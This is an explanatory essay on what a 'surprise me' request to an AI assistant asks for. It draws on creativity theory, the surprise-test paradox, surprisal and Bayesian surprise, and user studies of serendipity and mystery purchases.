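# How an AI should interpret a request to be surprised

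## What does someone who says "surprise me" ask for?

Someone who says "surprise me" asks for something they would not have predicted, without saying what. People make this request of chatbots, coding assistants and recommendation services, sometimes in other words such as "do something unexpected". The request lets the system choose and rules out the answer the user already had in mind. A request can do one of these without the other. A diner who tells the waiter "you choose" gives up the choice but may be happy with the house special. A parent who asks for a name that no other child in the class will have wants something unusual, but has said fairly exactly in what way.

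The user also expects to like the result, though few people say so. *SpecEval* (2025) reprints the passage on creativity from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. According to that passage, the assistant should aim for "delightful surprise" when the occasion suits it, but not at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness. An assistant can easily produce unusual answers, but it is much harder to know which of them will delight this particular user.

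Little research has examined requests to be surprised. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from work on creativity, consumer choice and recommendation.

### Why people ask

People may ask for a surprise because they are bored. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) describes an assistant for people whose recommendation feeds have gone stale, which includes a button for requesting a surprise. Many of these people cannot name what they would rather see, which is another reason to let someone else choose.

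Others would rather not decide. *Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, reports eight experiments in which consumers handed over difficult choices regardless of how important the decision was or whether the person taking it over was an expert. They did so to avoid responsibility for a choice they might regret. These consumers handed their choices to other people, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that some users who type "surprise me" when asking what to have for dinner mean "decide for me" and would be happy with an ordinary meal.

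A designer or a writer may want a fresh idea and be willing to throw away nine suggestions to get one. Other people are playing, or want to see what the system can do. The survey behind *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) lists both fun and curiosity as possible main reasons for using a character chatbot. Someone testing a system may enjoy an answer with no practical use, which would annoy the designer. The words "surprise me" alone therefore don't show which kind of answer a person wants.

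### Three cases

A cook who asks a chatbot for a surprising dinner lets it choose the dish, but she still does the cooking. She can read the recipe it suggests and ask for another before she makes anything.

A site owner asks a coding assistant to "add something unexpected" to his website, and the assistant edits the site's files. He can reverse the edit if he notices it, but visitors who didn't ask for a surprise may see it first.

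A traveller lets an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) use a payment card and asks it for a surprise weekend away. She has named no destination, hotel or price. *Paying for What You'll Like?* opens with a human precedent, an airline that sells "blind bookings", where customers learn their destination only the day before they leave.

The traveller's request conflicts with how people generally like to use agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Willingness to delegate varied considerably across parts of life, but in their written answers people tended to favour letting the AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. If the traveller keeps the final decision by approving the destination before the agent pays for it, she loses the surprise. The survey was about AI agents,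 so it is only indirect evidence about surprise.

### How the system arrives at an answer

All three assistants run on language models, which work with tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because of this random choice, two cooks who type the same request can get different dinner suggestions.

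Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and at temperature T the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, and that at T = 1 "pasta" has a probability of 80% and "risotto" 20%. At T = 2 the odds shrink from four to one to two to one, or about 67% against 33%. At T = 0.5 they grow to sixteen to one, and pasta comes up about 94% of the time. A higher temperature lifts all the unlikely tokens, including the ones that would wreck the sentence. Morain and Ventura, in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, recount an experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues on short stories from Llama 2-Chat, a model from 2023. Temperature alone was not enough to control whether the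 stories came out both novel and coherent.

A model that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers therefore train it further to make it an assistant, which is called post-training. They often use a reward model, a separate model trained on human judgements to score answers. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, in which the assistant writes a group of answers to the same prompt and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

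An agent is a model that can use tools. To book a room, the model writes a command that other software executes. That software contacts the hotel and returns the reply as text, and the model continues from there. Once the command runs, the traveller's money is gone, so a wrong guess about her wishes is more serious than a bad recipe. OpenAI (2025) wants its assistant to identify actions that are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. When a user asks to be surprised, nearly every action depends on such assumptions.

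### Surprise, novelty, diversity and randomness

People use these words more or less interchangeably, and so do many researchers. They come apart quite easily.

Surprise is the mismatch between an outcome and what a particular person expected. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) gives the example of a driver who thinks she has just clicked the unlock button and finds the car door locked. She has come across many locked car doors before, but this one surprises her because she expected it to be unlocked.

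An output's novelty is its distance from a stated set of earlier outputs, and it doesn't depend on who is looking. In *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, Yang and Tuzhilin (2026) imagine a keyboard whose letters are in an order no earlier keyboard has used. The keyboard is new, but nobody is surprised by it, because anyone can see that the letters could be rearranged.

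Barto and colleagues explain that detecting novelty requires searching memory, while surprise requires a prediction to compare with the event. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an experiment in which people made sequences of choices in an environment that could change. Surprise altered how fast they revised what they had learned, while novelty led them to explore.

Rarity is a poor guide to whether something is novel or surprising. Barto and colleagues point out that an event that happened once, years ago, can be very improbable and still familiar when it happens again. Common things can also surprise, as in their example of a comic piece by the composer Peter Schickele, which quotes a well-known Beethoven theme but replaces Beethoven's ending with a banal one. Beethoven's ending is extremely rare in Western music and Schickele's is commonplace, yet Schickele's makes listeners burst out laughing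 because they know how the piece should go. Similarly, a cook who has come to expect smoked miso from her chatbot may be more surprised by a plain omelette.

Diversity is how much several answers to the same request differ from one another. If a chatbot suggests lasagne, roast chicken, lentil soup and fish pie on four successive evenings, its answers are diverse, but the cook might have guessed every one. Albalak and colleagues separate diversity from what they call deviation, the distance of an answer from a reference set. A group of answers can vary widely and still, as a whole, stay centred on the usual ones.

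Randomness describes how a choice is made. If the cook rolls a die to pick from her six usual dinners, she cannot predict which one will come up, but none of them would surprise her. A string of random letters is so improbable that a formula measuring surprise by improbability alone scores it highly, but it is useless as a dinner suggestion.

### Boden's three conditions

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines a creative idea or artefact as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Her examples of ideas include jokes and cooking recipes, so the definition covers the cook's request. Boden adds surprise to novelty and value, the two conditions most psychologists use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023).

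She distinguishes three ways in which an idea can surprise. It may be merely unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a person's existing style of thinking in a way the person hadn't realised was possible. Or it may seem impossible until someone thinks of it. In the kitchen, strawberries with black pepper might be an example of the first, oats cooked like a risotto of the second, and an ice cream that sets when hot and melts as it cools of the third. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) treats these as rising levels of abstraction, from combining familiar elements to changing the style of thinking itself.

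Boden's remarks on the simplest kind, the unfamiliar combination, are the most useful for a machine. A computer can easily combine two ideas at random, which she compares to shaking marbles in a bag. People value the result only if they can find an intelligible link between the ideas. If the site owner's assistant added a burst of confetti to the order confirmation page, visitors would understand why. Confetti on the refund page would be just as unexpected, but customers might well take it as mockery.

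"New" also needs a reference point. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Albalak and colleagues adopt the psychological sense for language models because it can be tested against a record of a model's earlier outputs, whereas it is nearly impossible to check whether an idea is new to all of history.

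When someone asks to be surprised, the idea has to surprise them. Neither sense quite captures this, because both depend on who produced the idea. A dish that is common in Oaxaca can surprise a cook in Leeds, even if the chatbot has suggested it to a million other people.

The value condition has attracted the most argument. Its defenders like to cite Immanuel Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense". Yang and Tuzhilin build the condition into a formula, in which creativity is the product of newness, value and surprise, each raised to a power that depends on the field:

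C = N^α · V^β · S^γ

They multiply the scores for newness, surprise and value, and reject an earlier formula that adds them. An inedible dinner might score 0.9 for newness, 0.9 for surprise and 0 for value. Adding the scores gives it 1.8, while multiplying them rightly gives it 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several counterexamples to the view that creative things must be valuable, including ingenious murders and instruments of torture. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply that even a torture device that fails at torture could be creative. They may be right about the word "creative", but that makes little difference to the cook, who asked for a dinner. Gaut's weaker condition isn't enough for her or the site owner either, since a well-made fake bankruptcy notice on his home page would meet it.

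### Approval before and approval after

The value of a result to the user depends on whether she endorses it, which she can do before or after seeing it. Beforehand, she can approve only a kind of result, as when the traveller agrees to a weekend away but not to Gdańsk in particular. Afterwards, she can approve the particular result, even if she would have rejected it in advance. A cook who would have refused any recipe with anchovies may love the one she has just eaten. A reward model's score is a substitute for both kinds of approval. It estimates how the people who supplied the training judgements would rate an answer, and the user was probably not one of them.

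There is some experimental evidence for the opposite failure, in which people like the idea of a surprise but not the surprise itself. Li and Buechel (2018), in *Misguided Preference for Mysterious Consumption*, offered people boxes of well-known snacks, some with the contents listed and some sold as a mystery. People were willing to pay about 54% more for a mystery box than for an average box with known contents. They also expected to enjoy the mystery box more than they did, with an average predicted response of 5.47 and an actual one of 4.64, while their predictions for the known boxes were about right. But when the alternative was a box they could fill themselves, only 23% chose the mystery.

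In the last of the four studies, people opened real boxes containing the same snacks. Those who had a mystery box rated their happiness at 5.29 on average on a seven-point scale, against 5.75 for those who knew what was inside. This evidence is modest, because the difference is only about half a point and was reported on a conference poster. It is also indirect, because no AI system chose the snacks. *Revisiting surprise appeals* (Schumacher, Goukens and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from ten studies of surprise labels, such as the "Surprise Me" that Netflix put on its "Play Something" feature. The label made people more likely to choose an experience but could lead them to consume less of it, particularly when the experience differed little from usual.

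One more group in Li and Buechel's study got the same snacks as an unannounced surprise, and they were the happiest, at 6.06. A user who asks for a surprise can't get an unannounced one, because she already knows it is coming.

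## How can a surprise that was asked for still surprise?

Someone who asks for a surprise expects one. A cook who asks for a surprising dish will expect an odd one, so it seems that only an ordinary dish could surprise her. With a little thought, she could predict that too.

### The announced test

Philosophers have argued about a similar puzzle since the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a teacher who tells a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday to expect a surprise test next week, meaning that nobody will know the day in advance. A student replies that this is impossible. The test can't be on Friday, because by Thursday everyone would know that only Friday was left. With Friday ruled out, the class could foresee a Wednesday test on Tuesday, and by the same reasoning a Monday test on Sunday. Yet teachers do announce surprise tests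 that still surprise people.

D. J. O'Connor, who published the first response in 1948, sided with the student. He compared the announcement with "I am not speaking now", a consistent sentence that nobody can truthfully say aloud. On his view, a teacher who wants to surprise a class should keep quiet, and a user who says "surprise me" spoils her own surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the announcement tells the students a test is coming, but they still don't know the day.

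W. V. O. Quine (1953) instead faulted the student's assumption that he knows the announcement is true, and took the argument to refute only that assumption. Since the student doesn't know that the teacher will keep her word, he couldn't foresee a test on any of the three days, even Friday. The encyclopedia entry objects that students do seem to learn from a teacher's statements about her plans, such as which topics she will cover.

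The cook's request makes sense whoever is right about the test, because the student's argument has to start from a last day and her request has no equivalent. Suppose she is 95% sure that the chatbot will suggest something unusual, and can imagine 200 unusual dishes, all equally likely. Each unusual dish then has a probability of less than half a percent, so she expects something unusual but has almost no idea what it will be. If she gives the remaining 5% to her usual lasagne, lasagne is still the most likely single dish.

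The puzzle does return when there are very few options. If a town has two hotels and the traveller always stays at the same one, she can work out what "surprise me" will get her. The agent could toss a coin, as some game theorists advise the teacher to pick the day at random. But then the traveller sometimes gets her usual hotel, just as the teacher's draw sometimes lands on Friday.

### Surprising oneself

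A second objection is that people can't bring about some states by aiming at them. The social theorist Jon Elster discusses such states, including spontaneity, in *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (Cambridge University Press, published online 2016). They come about only as by-products of actions people take for other reasons, because trying to produce them gets in the way. Elster calls it a "moral fallacy" to pursue them directly.

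Surprise looks like one of these states if the cook tries to produce it alone. To surprise herself with a dinner, she would have to choose it, and then she would know what it was. Elster considers whether people could get around the problem indirectly, and delegation seems to work for surprise. The cook lets someone else choose, and she doesn't know the choice until she sees it.

Elster also thinks it self-defeating to order other people into such states. "Be spontaneous!" fails because whoever obeys is following an order. "Surprise me!" doesn't have this problem, since the person who gives the order is the one surprised, and the one who obeys can plan as carefully as he likes. But a woman who tells her husband to surprise her with a present can't have the pleasure of his having thought of giving her one unprompted, though she may not guess what it is.

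### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Whether the cook is surprised, and how much, depends on what one measures. The older measure is surprisal, which *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* defines as the negative logarithm of an event's probability p:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Getting heads on a fair coin flip has a surprisal of one bit. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, so one drawn at random, with each equally likely, has a surprisal of 10 × log₂ 26, or about 47 bits, the same as 47 heads in a row.

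Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure instead how far an observation changes someone's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis M about the world (the prior) and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing the data D (the posterior). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which for a list of separate hypotheses is

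S(D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

Say that a diner is 90% sure that a restaurant sticks to standard dishes, and gives 10% to the idea that its chef is adventurous. The waiter brings a dish that a standard kitchen would serve 2% of the time and an adventurous one 18%. Because the dish is nine times as likely under the second hypothesis, the diner's beliefs move from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5. The Bayesian surprise is

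0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits

Itti and Baldi name their unit the "wow", so the dish scores 0.74 wows.

The ten letters may score zero. If they come from a password generator and the user is wondering which of two random-number methods it uses, the string won't change her beliefs, because both methods would produce it with the same tiny probability. Itti and Baldi make the same point about outliers in general: an observation that is very improbable under every hypothesis doesn't help decide between them.

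*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses surprisal as the sum of Bayesian surprise and a second term, which measures how improbable the observation remains under the hypotheses that the observer ends up believing. The diner's dish had an overall probability of 3.6%, or 4.8 bits of surprisal. Of these, 0.74 bits were Bayesian surprise, the change in her beliefs, and about 4.06 came from chance in which dish the kitchen sent out. All 47 bits of the password's surprisal came from chance.

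If a cook asked a chatbot for a dinner idea and got ten random letters, the reply would be surprising, at least the first time, because it would change the cook's beliefs. The cook would begin to suspect that the chatbot was broken. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes a similar effect in television viewers, who are highly surprised when static suddenly fills the screen. Itti and Baldi point out that random pixels soon stop being surprising, even though every new frame is as improbable as the last. Likewise, the cook would learn very little that was new from a second string of letters.

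Some evidence suggests that people respond more to changes in belief than to rarity. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average, as measured by change in belief. This measure predicted where they looked better than the five others tested, including one based on outliers. But the beliefs were a computer model's guesses about small patches of the image, which are very different from a cook's beliefs about dinner. *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* is closer to the cook's case because it concerns beliefs that people can put into words. When children made an explicit prediction before seeing the outcome, their pupil responses matched the change in their beliefs best. Measures based on surprisal didn't match their responses, whether or not they had predicted first.

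Bayesian surprise therefore fits the request better, because an assistant can't score well on it by producing noise. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to decide which hypotheses count, and the assistant can only guess at the cook's prior. For example, a dish of lamb with anchovies might change her beliefs about lamb a good deal without changing her beliefs about how adventurous the chatbot is.

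The measure also doesn't account for whether the change is welcome. Suppose the diner was 90% sure the kitchen was clean, and a hair in the soup brings that down to 50%. That is another 0.74 bits. One remedy is to factor in the user's approval afterwards. *Engineering Serendipity through Recommendations of Items with Atypical Aspects* (Aditya, Bunescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition by Hasan and Bunescu that multiplies a user's rating of an item by its Bayesian surprise. The rating scale needs to start at zero or below, because on a scale of one to five stars, a revolting one-star dish with 4 bits of Bayesian surprise would score 4, while a delicious five-star dish with 0.74 bits would score only 3.7.

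### An audience that knows the policy

Even an audience that knows exactly how its entertainer works can be surprised. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, imagine a novelist, Mrs. X, whose books all begin with a body in a country house. She chooses each chapter's clue at random, according to a fixed policy. Her readers know the policy but not the next clue. The surprise in a chapter depends on how far its clue shifts their beliefs about the murderer.

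What readers know limits how much a mystery writer can surprise them. If they are 90% sure that the butler did it, the butler has to be guilty in 90% of the books that reach that point. Their belief before a chapter must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after it. If they could predict which way the chapter would change their minds, they would have changed them already.

In a three-chapter mystery with a single suspect, readers might start out thinking the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. If the writer reveals the answer all at once, their belief moves by 50 percentage points. To create the most surprise on average, the writer uses the first chapter to move them to 25% or 75%. The second chapter is equally likely to settle the question or return them to 50%, in which case the third settles it. Their belief moves by a total of 50 points in half of these books and 100 in the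 other half. The average is 75 points, 50% more than from revealing the answer all at once.

Mrs. X will be tempted to write only the more exciting half. But then readers would know that the first clue would always come to nothing, and they would ignore it. Ely and colleagues show that if she can't resist the temptation, she can do no better on average than revealing everything at once. Some of her books have to be dull for the others to be surprising. For the same reason, they argue, if a sports channel reran only matches with great comebacks, none of the comebacks would surprise its viewers.

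The same holds for the teacher. Ely and colleagues mention a version of the puzzle in which a hangman wants to surprise a prisoner. Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal (2000) worked out the hangman's best policy if he can commit to one, measuring surprise by the surprisal of the hanging on the day it happens. On that measure, the teacher should hold her test on Monday about 25% of the time, on Wednesday 27% and on Friday 47%. The Friday tests would surprise nobody, since no other day is left, but they keep tests on the earlier days unlikely and therefore surprising.

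An assistant that hears "surprise me" every evening is in much the same position as Mrs. X, and may need to suggest something plain now and then. A plain suggestion is harder to justify to a cook who asks only once a year. The model also assumes that readers update their beliefs perfectly, and experiments have tested only some of it. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) used a task based on blackjack and supported the definition of suspense, which concerns how far beliefs are about to move, but the definition of surprise remains untested.

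### Why a recipe for surprise wears out

Ely tells the journalist Stephen Dubner in *How to Create Suspense* that the ability to change someone's beliefs is a scarce resource. Dubner's example of someone who has run short of it is M. Night Shyamalan, a film director known for his twist endings, whose films Dubner finds less and less thrilling.

The diner's case shows how quickly this can happen. After the first odd dish, she thinks the chef is equally likely to be standard or adventurous. A second dish that is equally strong evidence raises her probability that the chef is adventurous to 90%, which is 0.53 bits of Bayesian surprise. A third brings only 0.10 bits and a fourth about 0.01, though each may be as rare as the first, because by then she is almost certain that the chef is adventurous.

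Ueda, Sekoguchi and Yanagisawa (2021), in *How predictability affects habituation to novelty*, model how people get used to things as this kind of decline. They tested the model on sixteen young men, who watched short videos of someone striking a percussion instrument. In some videos the sound was wrong, such as a hand drum making the rasp of a guiro. The men saw each video 60 times and rated their surprise at four points. Their ratings were highest at the start and then fell, except for familiar instruments that made the right sound. The model also predicted that surprise would fade faster when people started out less sure what to expect, and the ratings partly confirmed this.

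These men saw identical videos over and over, whereas a chatbot that always adds one strange ingredient to a familiar dish never repeats itself exactly. But the cook still gets used to the pattern behind the suggestions. The system that Aditya and colleagues built has this weakness. It searches customer reviews for restaurants with unusual features that match the user's interests, such as a collection of Batman comics for someone who loves them, and moves those restaurants up the list without telling the user why. Aditya and colleagues acknowledge that a frequent user will learn the pattern and begin to "expect the unexpected".

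Aditya and colleagues suggest choosing at random when to promote features that don't match the user's known interests, drawing on other sources of surprise, or sometimes going back to an ordinary ranking by stars. The last is close to Mrs. X's dull books. All three give up some expected usefulness, and the system would have to record what each user has already seen. They leave these ideas to future work, so it isn't clear how much randomness would be enough. Randomness alone probably wouldn't help for long if every draw came from the same small set of tricks.

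### Unpredictable but expected

To answer the request, a language model has to recognise that an unusual continuation can be the fitting one. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested this with sentences from earlier studies of human reading. In one, Mary is either boring or surprising, and she digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. People normally read the predictable word faster, but when they know that Mary is surprising, this tends to reverse by the end of the sentence, and "fork" becomes easier to read than "shovel".

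The first experiment measured the surprisal of each word in nine models from the Llama and Qwen families. "Fork" was more probable when Mary was called surprising than when she was called boring, but it was never more probable than "shovel". The same held for the other kinds of sentence that Liu and colleagues tried. Their explanation also applies to the cook's lasagne. Mary might use many odd tools, and each gets a small share of the probability, so the ordinary tool remains the most likely single word.

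When Liu and colleagues had models complete the sentences themselves, the models chose more varied and less typical tools when Mary was surprising. Their variety increased less than people's did, though. Entropy, a measure of variety, rose from 1.62 to 2.56 for people's completions but only from 1.77 to 2.04 for the models'.

In the third experiment, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected each word. This time, GPT-5 and two Qwen models rated the fork above the shovel when Mary was described as surprising. The result may overstate their ability, because a story in which a surprising person digs with a shovel is slightly incoherent, and Liu and colleagues concede that the models may have been reacting to that.

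The models did much worse when the cue was less explicit. The sentence "What she was digging the hole with was a fork" leads human readers to expect something worth mentioning, but in 88% of the reasoning summaries for sentences of this kind, the models concluded that the odd word didn't fit. None of them favoured the unusual word when the only cue was that two people were texting each other, even though people rarely text about something completely ordinary. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in these experiments asked a model for a surprise. "Surprise me" is at least as explicit as calling Mary surprising, so it should be one of the easier cues to pick up, but a model may well miss a user's hint that she is tired of pasta.

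## What kinds of surprise do people welcome?

An assistant that recognises a request for surprise still has to find a surprise the person will like. Most of the evidence is indirect, because the people in the studies never asked to be surprised. The closest to an exception is RED-REC, Xie and Qi's assistant for stale recommendation feeds, which has a button reading "Surprise me with something completely new". Both researchers work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content platform, and they used posts from it in their test.

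### New posts among familiar ones

Xie and Qi first interviewed 12 people aged 21 to 32 who used such feeds every day. All complained of repetition, and nine wanted something different but couldn't say what. One described opening the search box and just staring at it. When they tried a prototype, all 12 first clicked one of the options it offered instead of typing.

After someone has scrolled past about 20 posts, RED-REC offers to describe the feed, for instance as 75% food and fashion, and shows three or four options, such as more travel, less food or a surprise. It asks at most one follow-up question, then replaces 20 to 30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes, so even a user who asks for something completely new sees mostly familiar posts at first.

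The lab study had 28 participants aged 19 to 34. At the start, about 80% of the posts in each feed came from two or three categories, and participants had 15 minutes to explore each feed. Everyone used a plain feed and a feed with a search bar. Then 14 people used RED-REC, while the other 14 used a chat window with the same language model, where they had to write first. The serendipity score measures agreement with statements such as "I was pleasantly surprised by some of the new content".

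| Average result | Plain feed | Search | Chat window | RED-REC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories viewed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Serendipity (1–7) | 2.86 | 3.64 | 4.31 | 5.72 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | – | – | 4.89 | 5.14 |

The fairest comparison is with the chat window, since everyone had already used the other two. RED-REC did much better on variety and serendipity. Unlike the chat window, it started the conversation, described the feed and offered options, and the results don't show which of the three mattered most.

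Xie and Qi emphasize that RED-REC users felt no less in control. But the groups were small, and the difference in control was too small to tell from chance. Going by the averages and spreads in the paper, the true score for RED-REC could be anywhere from about half a point below the chat window's to a whole point above it, so a modest loss of control is still possible.

Xie and Qi don't report how many people pressed the surprise button, or how much those people liked the results. One participant said they wouldn't have thought to ask for a surprise without seeing the option, so the button may create some of the demand for surprises. The successes Xie and Qi quote also fall short of "completely new". For example, one person learned from RED-REC that they had been lingering on outdoor posts, got more posts about hiking and camping, and realised that this was what they wanted.

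Participants liked the gradual change and called it natural, although two would have preferred a faster one. But everyone got the same gradual mix, so it's only a guess that people prefer surprises in small amounts. They also used RED-REC only once, for less than half an hour, when the assistant was still new to them.

### Wanting something weird

Some people want far more than a few hiking posts. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another while their human owners configure and steer them. The researchers interviewed 11 owners in July and August 2026. Some owners had agents whose posts were unusually varied and unlike those of other agents, and others had more typical agents.

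The owner whose words became the title hoped his agent might have an original thought. He avoided giving it a narrow task and talked to it about books that had influenced him, which he called giving it "a library card". Another owner, who used his agent for investment analysis, wanted more practical surprises. He judged a post by whether it raised a point he hadn't considered, from "a different but still grounded angle".

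Other owners had noticed that agents on Moltbook repeat themselves but were less bothered by it. One wanted his agent to do things as similarly as possible each time to avoid "unpleasant surprises", even though he described the agent as a fairly open-ended and playful project. Another didn't much mind what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma points and the site didn't treat it as spam.

Lai and colleagues then asked 53 owners to choose up to three of nine qualities by which they judged their agents. Originality was the most popular, chosen by 58.5%. Among owners whose agents wrote more varied posts than most, 68.6% chose it, compared with 38.9% of the other owners. Those other owners chose accuracy and reliability most often, though the difference between the groups on that quality could be chance. Of the owners who chose originality, 51.6% also chose accuracy or usefulness, compared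 with 86.4% of those who didn't choose it. This doesn't prove that owners who chose originality were happy with inaccurate posts, because they had only two other choices left.

The percentages are weak evidence about people in general. All 11 interviewees were men, most with technical backgrounds, and Lai and colleagues had told several of them that their agents stood out. The survey went only to owners of relatively distinctive agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable answer. An odd post on Moltbook also has little consequence for its owner, so the man who hoped for something weird there might feel differently about a weird hotel booking.

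People with work to do may not miss surprises. Shashwat, Xue and Lee (2026), in *Exploring Serendipity in Information Seeking for Digital Collections*, surveyed 30 people about the digital collection they used most, typically an archive or library they searched for research. Each person was asked what was frustrating about the collection and what would improve it, and only two of the 60 answers related to serendipity. The researchers conclude that users see serendipity as a bonus. People who sometimes browsed without a specific goal reported more serendipity than those who always had a specific goal.

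The survey found a correlation of 0.72 between how many chances for unexpected encounters a collection offers and how much serendipity people experience there. But the same people answered both sets of questions, and the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that a collection leads to the unexpected will almost certainly agree that they find things in it they weren't looking for.

Users were divided about AI features. One had found images through AI that they "didn't even realize" they wanted to see. Another had tried collections designed for serendipity and complained that they pushed useless material. People mostly came across these features while looking for something else, whereas a researcher who types "surprise me" has at least decided that this is a good time for a surprise.

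### What makes a find welcome

In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) asked 17 people in Belgium about valuable things they had discovered through recommendations on services such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram. They concluded that a serendipitous find has to be fortuitous, refreshing and enriching.

A find is fortuitous if the person came across it unintentionally and it was also unexpected, hard to find or a match for an interest they didn't know they had. Asking to be surprised seems to conflict with the first condition, but Binst and colleagues assumed that condition before they started, so their interviews aren't evidence that people enjoy a surprise less when they have asked for it. One of their own examples is close to a request, because the man was looking for something without knowing what it was. He had grown bored with his music and tried one genre after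 another, until a post about the band Behemoth reminded him that he hadn't listened to black metal for a while.

As this example also shows, a refreshing find doesn't have to be new. Another man enjoyed it when Spotify's weekly playlist included a song he hadn't heard in years. A woman liked hearing about unfamiliar series in the genre she always watches. She also loved *Squid Game*, which was nothing like her usual viewing, but said that something unusual has to be intriguing too. If the cook is like these people, a stew she last made ten years ago might please her more than a dish with five ingredients she has never heard of.

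Binst and colleagues call a find taste-broadening if it takes someone outside their usual preferences, and taste-deepening if it takes them further into those preferences. One man bought moccasins that he would never have picked for himself, and grew to like the style. Another discovered a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify, and he and his friends now go to a new wave festival every year. Someone who says "surprise me" could want either kind of find. An assistant that aimed as far as possible from the second man's usual choices would have missed the band, because he already liked the genre.

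A find is enriching if it is useful, inspiring, moving or valuable in some similar way, and has no harmful or discouraging side. One knitter sometimes saw projects on Instagram so difficult that they discouraged her. A spectacular recipe could easily discourage a cook who has only half an hour and one good pan.

These interviews involved 17 people, most of them under 40, so they are a better guide to the range of welcome surprises than to how common each kind is. Binst and colleagues also asked mainly about successes, and many interviewees struggled to remember a recommendation that had made a real difference to their lives.

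People might also show that they welcome a surprise by building on it. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, looked for this in stories that visitors to a Danish science museum wrote in turns with the language model GPT-4o. Over nine days, visitors in 768 sessions contributed to 27 stories, in 3,230 exchanges with the model. Fundal and colleagues used another language model to calculate two numbers for each turn. One, which they call novelty, is the average surprisal of its tokens given the text before it. The other, transience, is the average surprisal of the text that follows, given the turn. They then define

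resonance = novelty − transience

so that a turn has high resonance if it was hard to predict but makes the next part of the story easier to predict.

Fundal and colleagues found that more surprising turns had higher resonance, and concluded that surprising content tends to persist. But the formula for resonance makes this result almost inevitable. If a turn's novelty had no bearing on what came next, transience would be the same on average for dull and surprising turns, and each extra bit of novelty would add exactly one bit of resonance. The measured increase was 0.97 bits for the visitors' turns and 0.84 for the model's. Both are below one, which suggests that the rest of the story was, if anything, slightly less like the more surprising turns. The researchers also didn't ask the visitors which turns they enjoyed.

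### Taste and quality

Customers buying a surprise seem to accept uncertainty about matters of taste more readily than uncertainty about quality. *Mysterious Consumption* (Buechel and Li, 2023) calls the first kind horizontal and the second vertical. Not knowing whether a tub holds lemon or coconut ice cream is horizontal uncertainty, and not knowing whether the ice cream is fresh is vertical.

In the marketing newsletter *Make your products more desirable with £0*, Phill describes one of their experiments. People could choose an option with chocolate, strawberry and salted caramel, or get a random flavour from a set of ten that included lemon and coconut. Most chose the random flavour, even though 80% of people in earlier testing had named chocolate, strawberry or salted caramel as their favourite.

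The distinction between qualities people differ about and qualities nearly everyone wants more of is probably the most useful thing an assistant could take from consumer research. An assistant could vary the first kind and keep the second steady. A traveller may be delighted not to know whether she is going to Porto or Gdańsk, but she won't enjoy wondering whether the hotel is clean. A cook can leave the cuisine open and still expect the recipe to work. The line isn't always clear, since a bed in a shared dormitory is a matter of taste to some travellers and plainly a worse room to others.

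Chicago Booth's *How Companies Can Cash In on Uncertainty* offers some evidence on the other side. In an experiment it describes, about 1,500 people online were offered a free coffee sample, then the chance to sign up for a free trial of a coffee subscription. Half expected a particular Italian roast. The other half expected a random pick from five roasts with different customer ratings, so this second group was unsure about quality as well as taste. Everyone got the Italian roast, but 45% of the second group signed up, compared with 39% of the first. Perhaps the risk of a worse coffee didn't put them off because the sample was free, whereas the traveller would be paying for her hotel.

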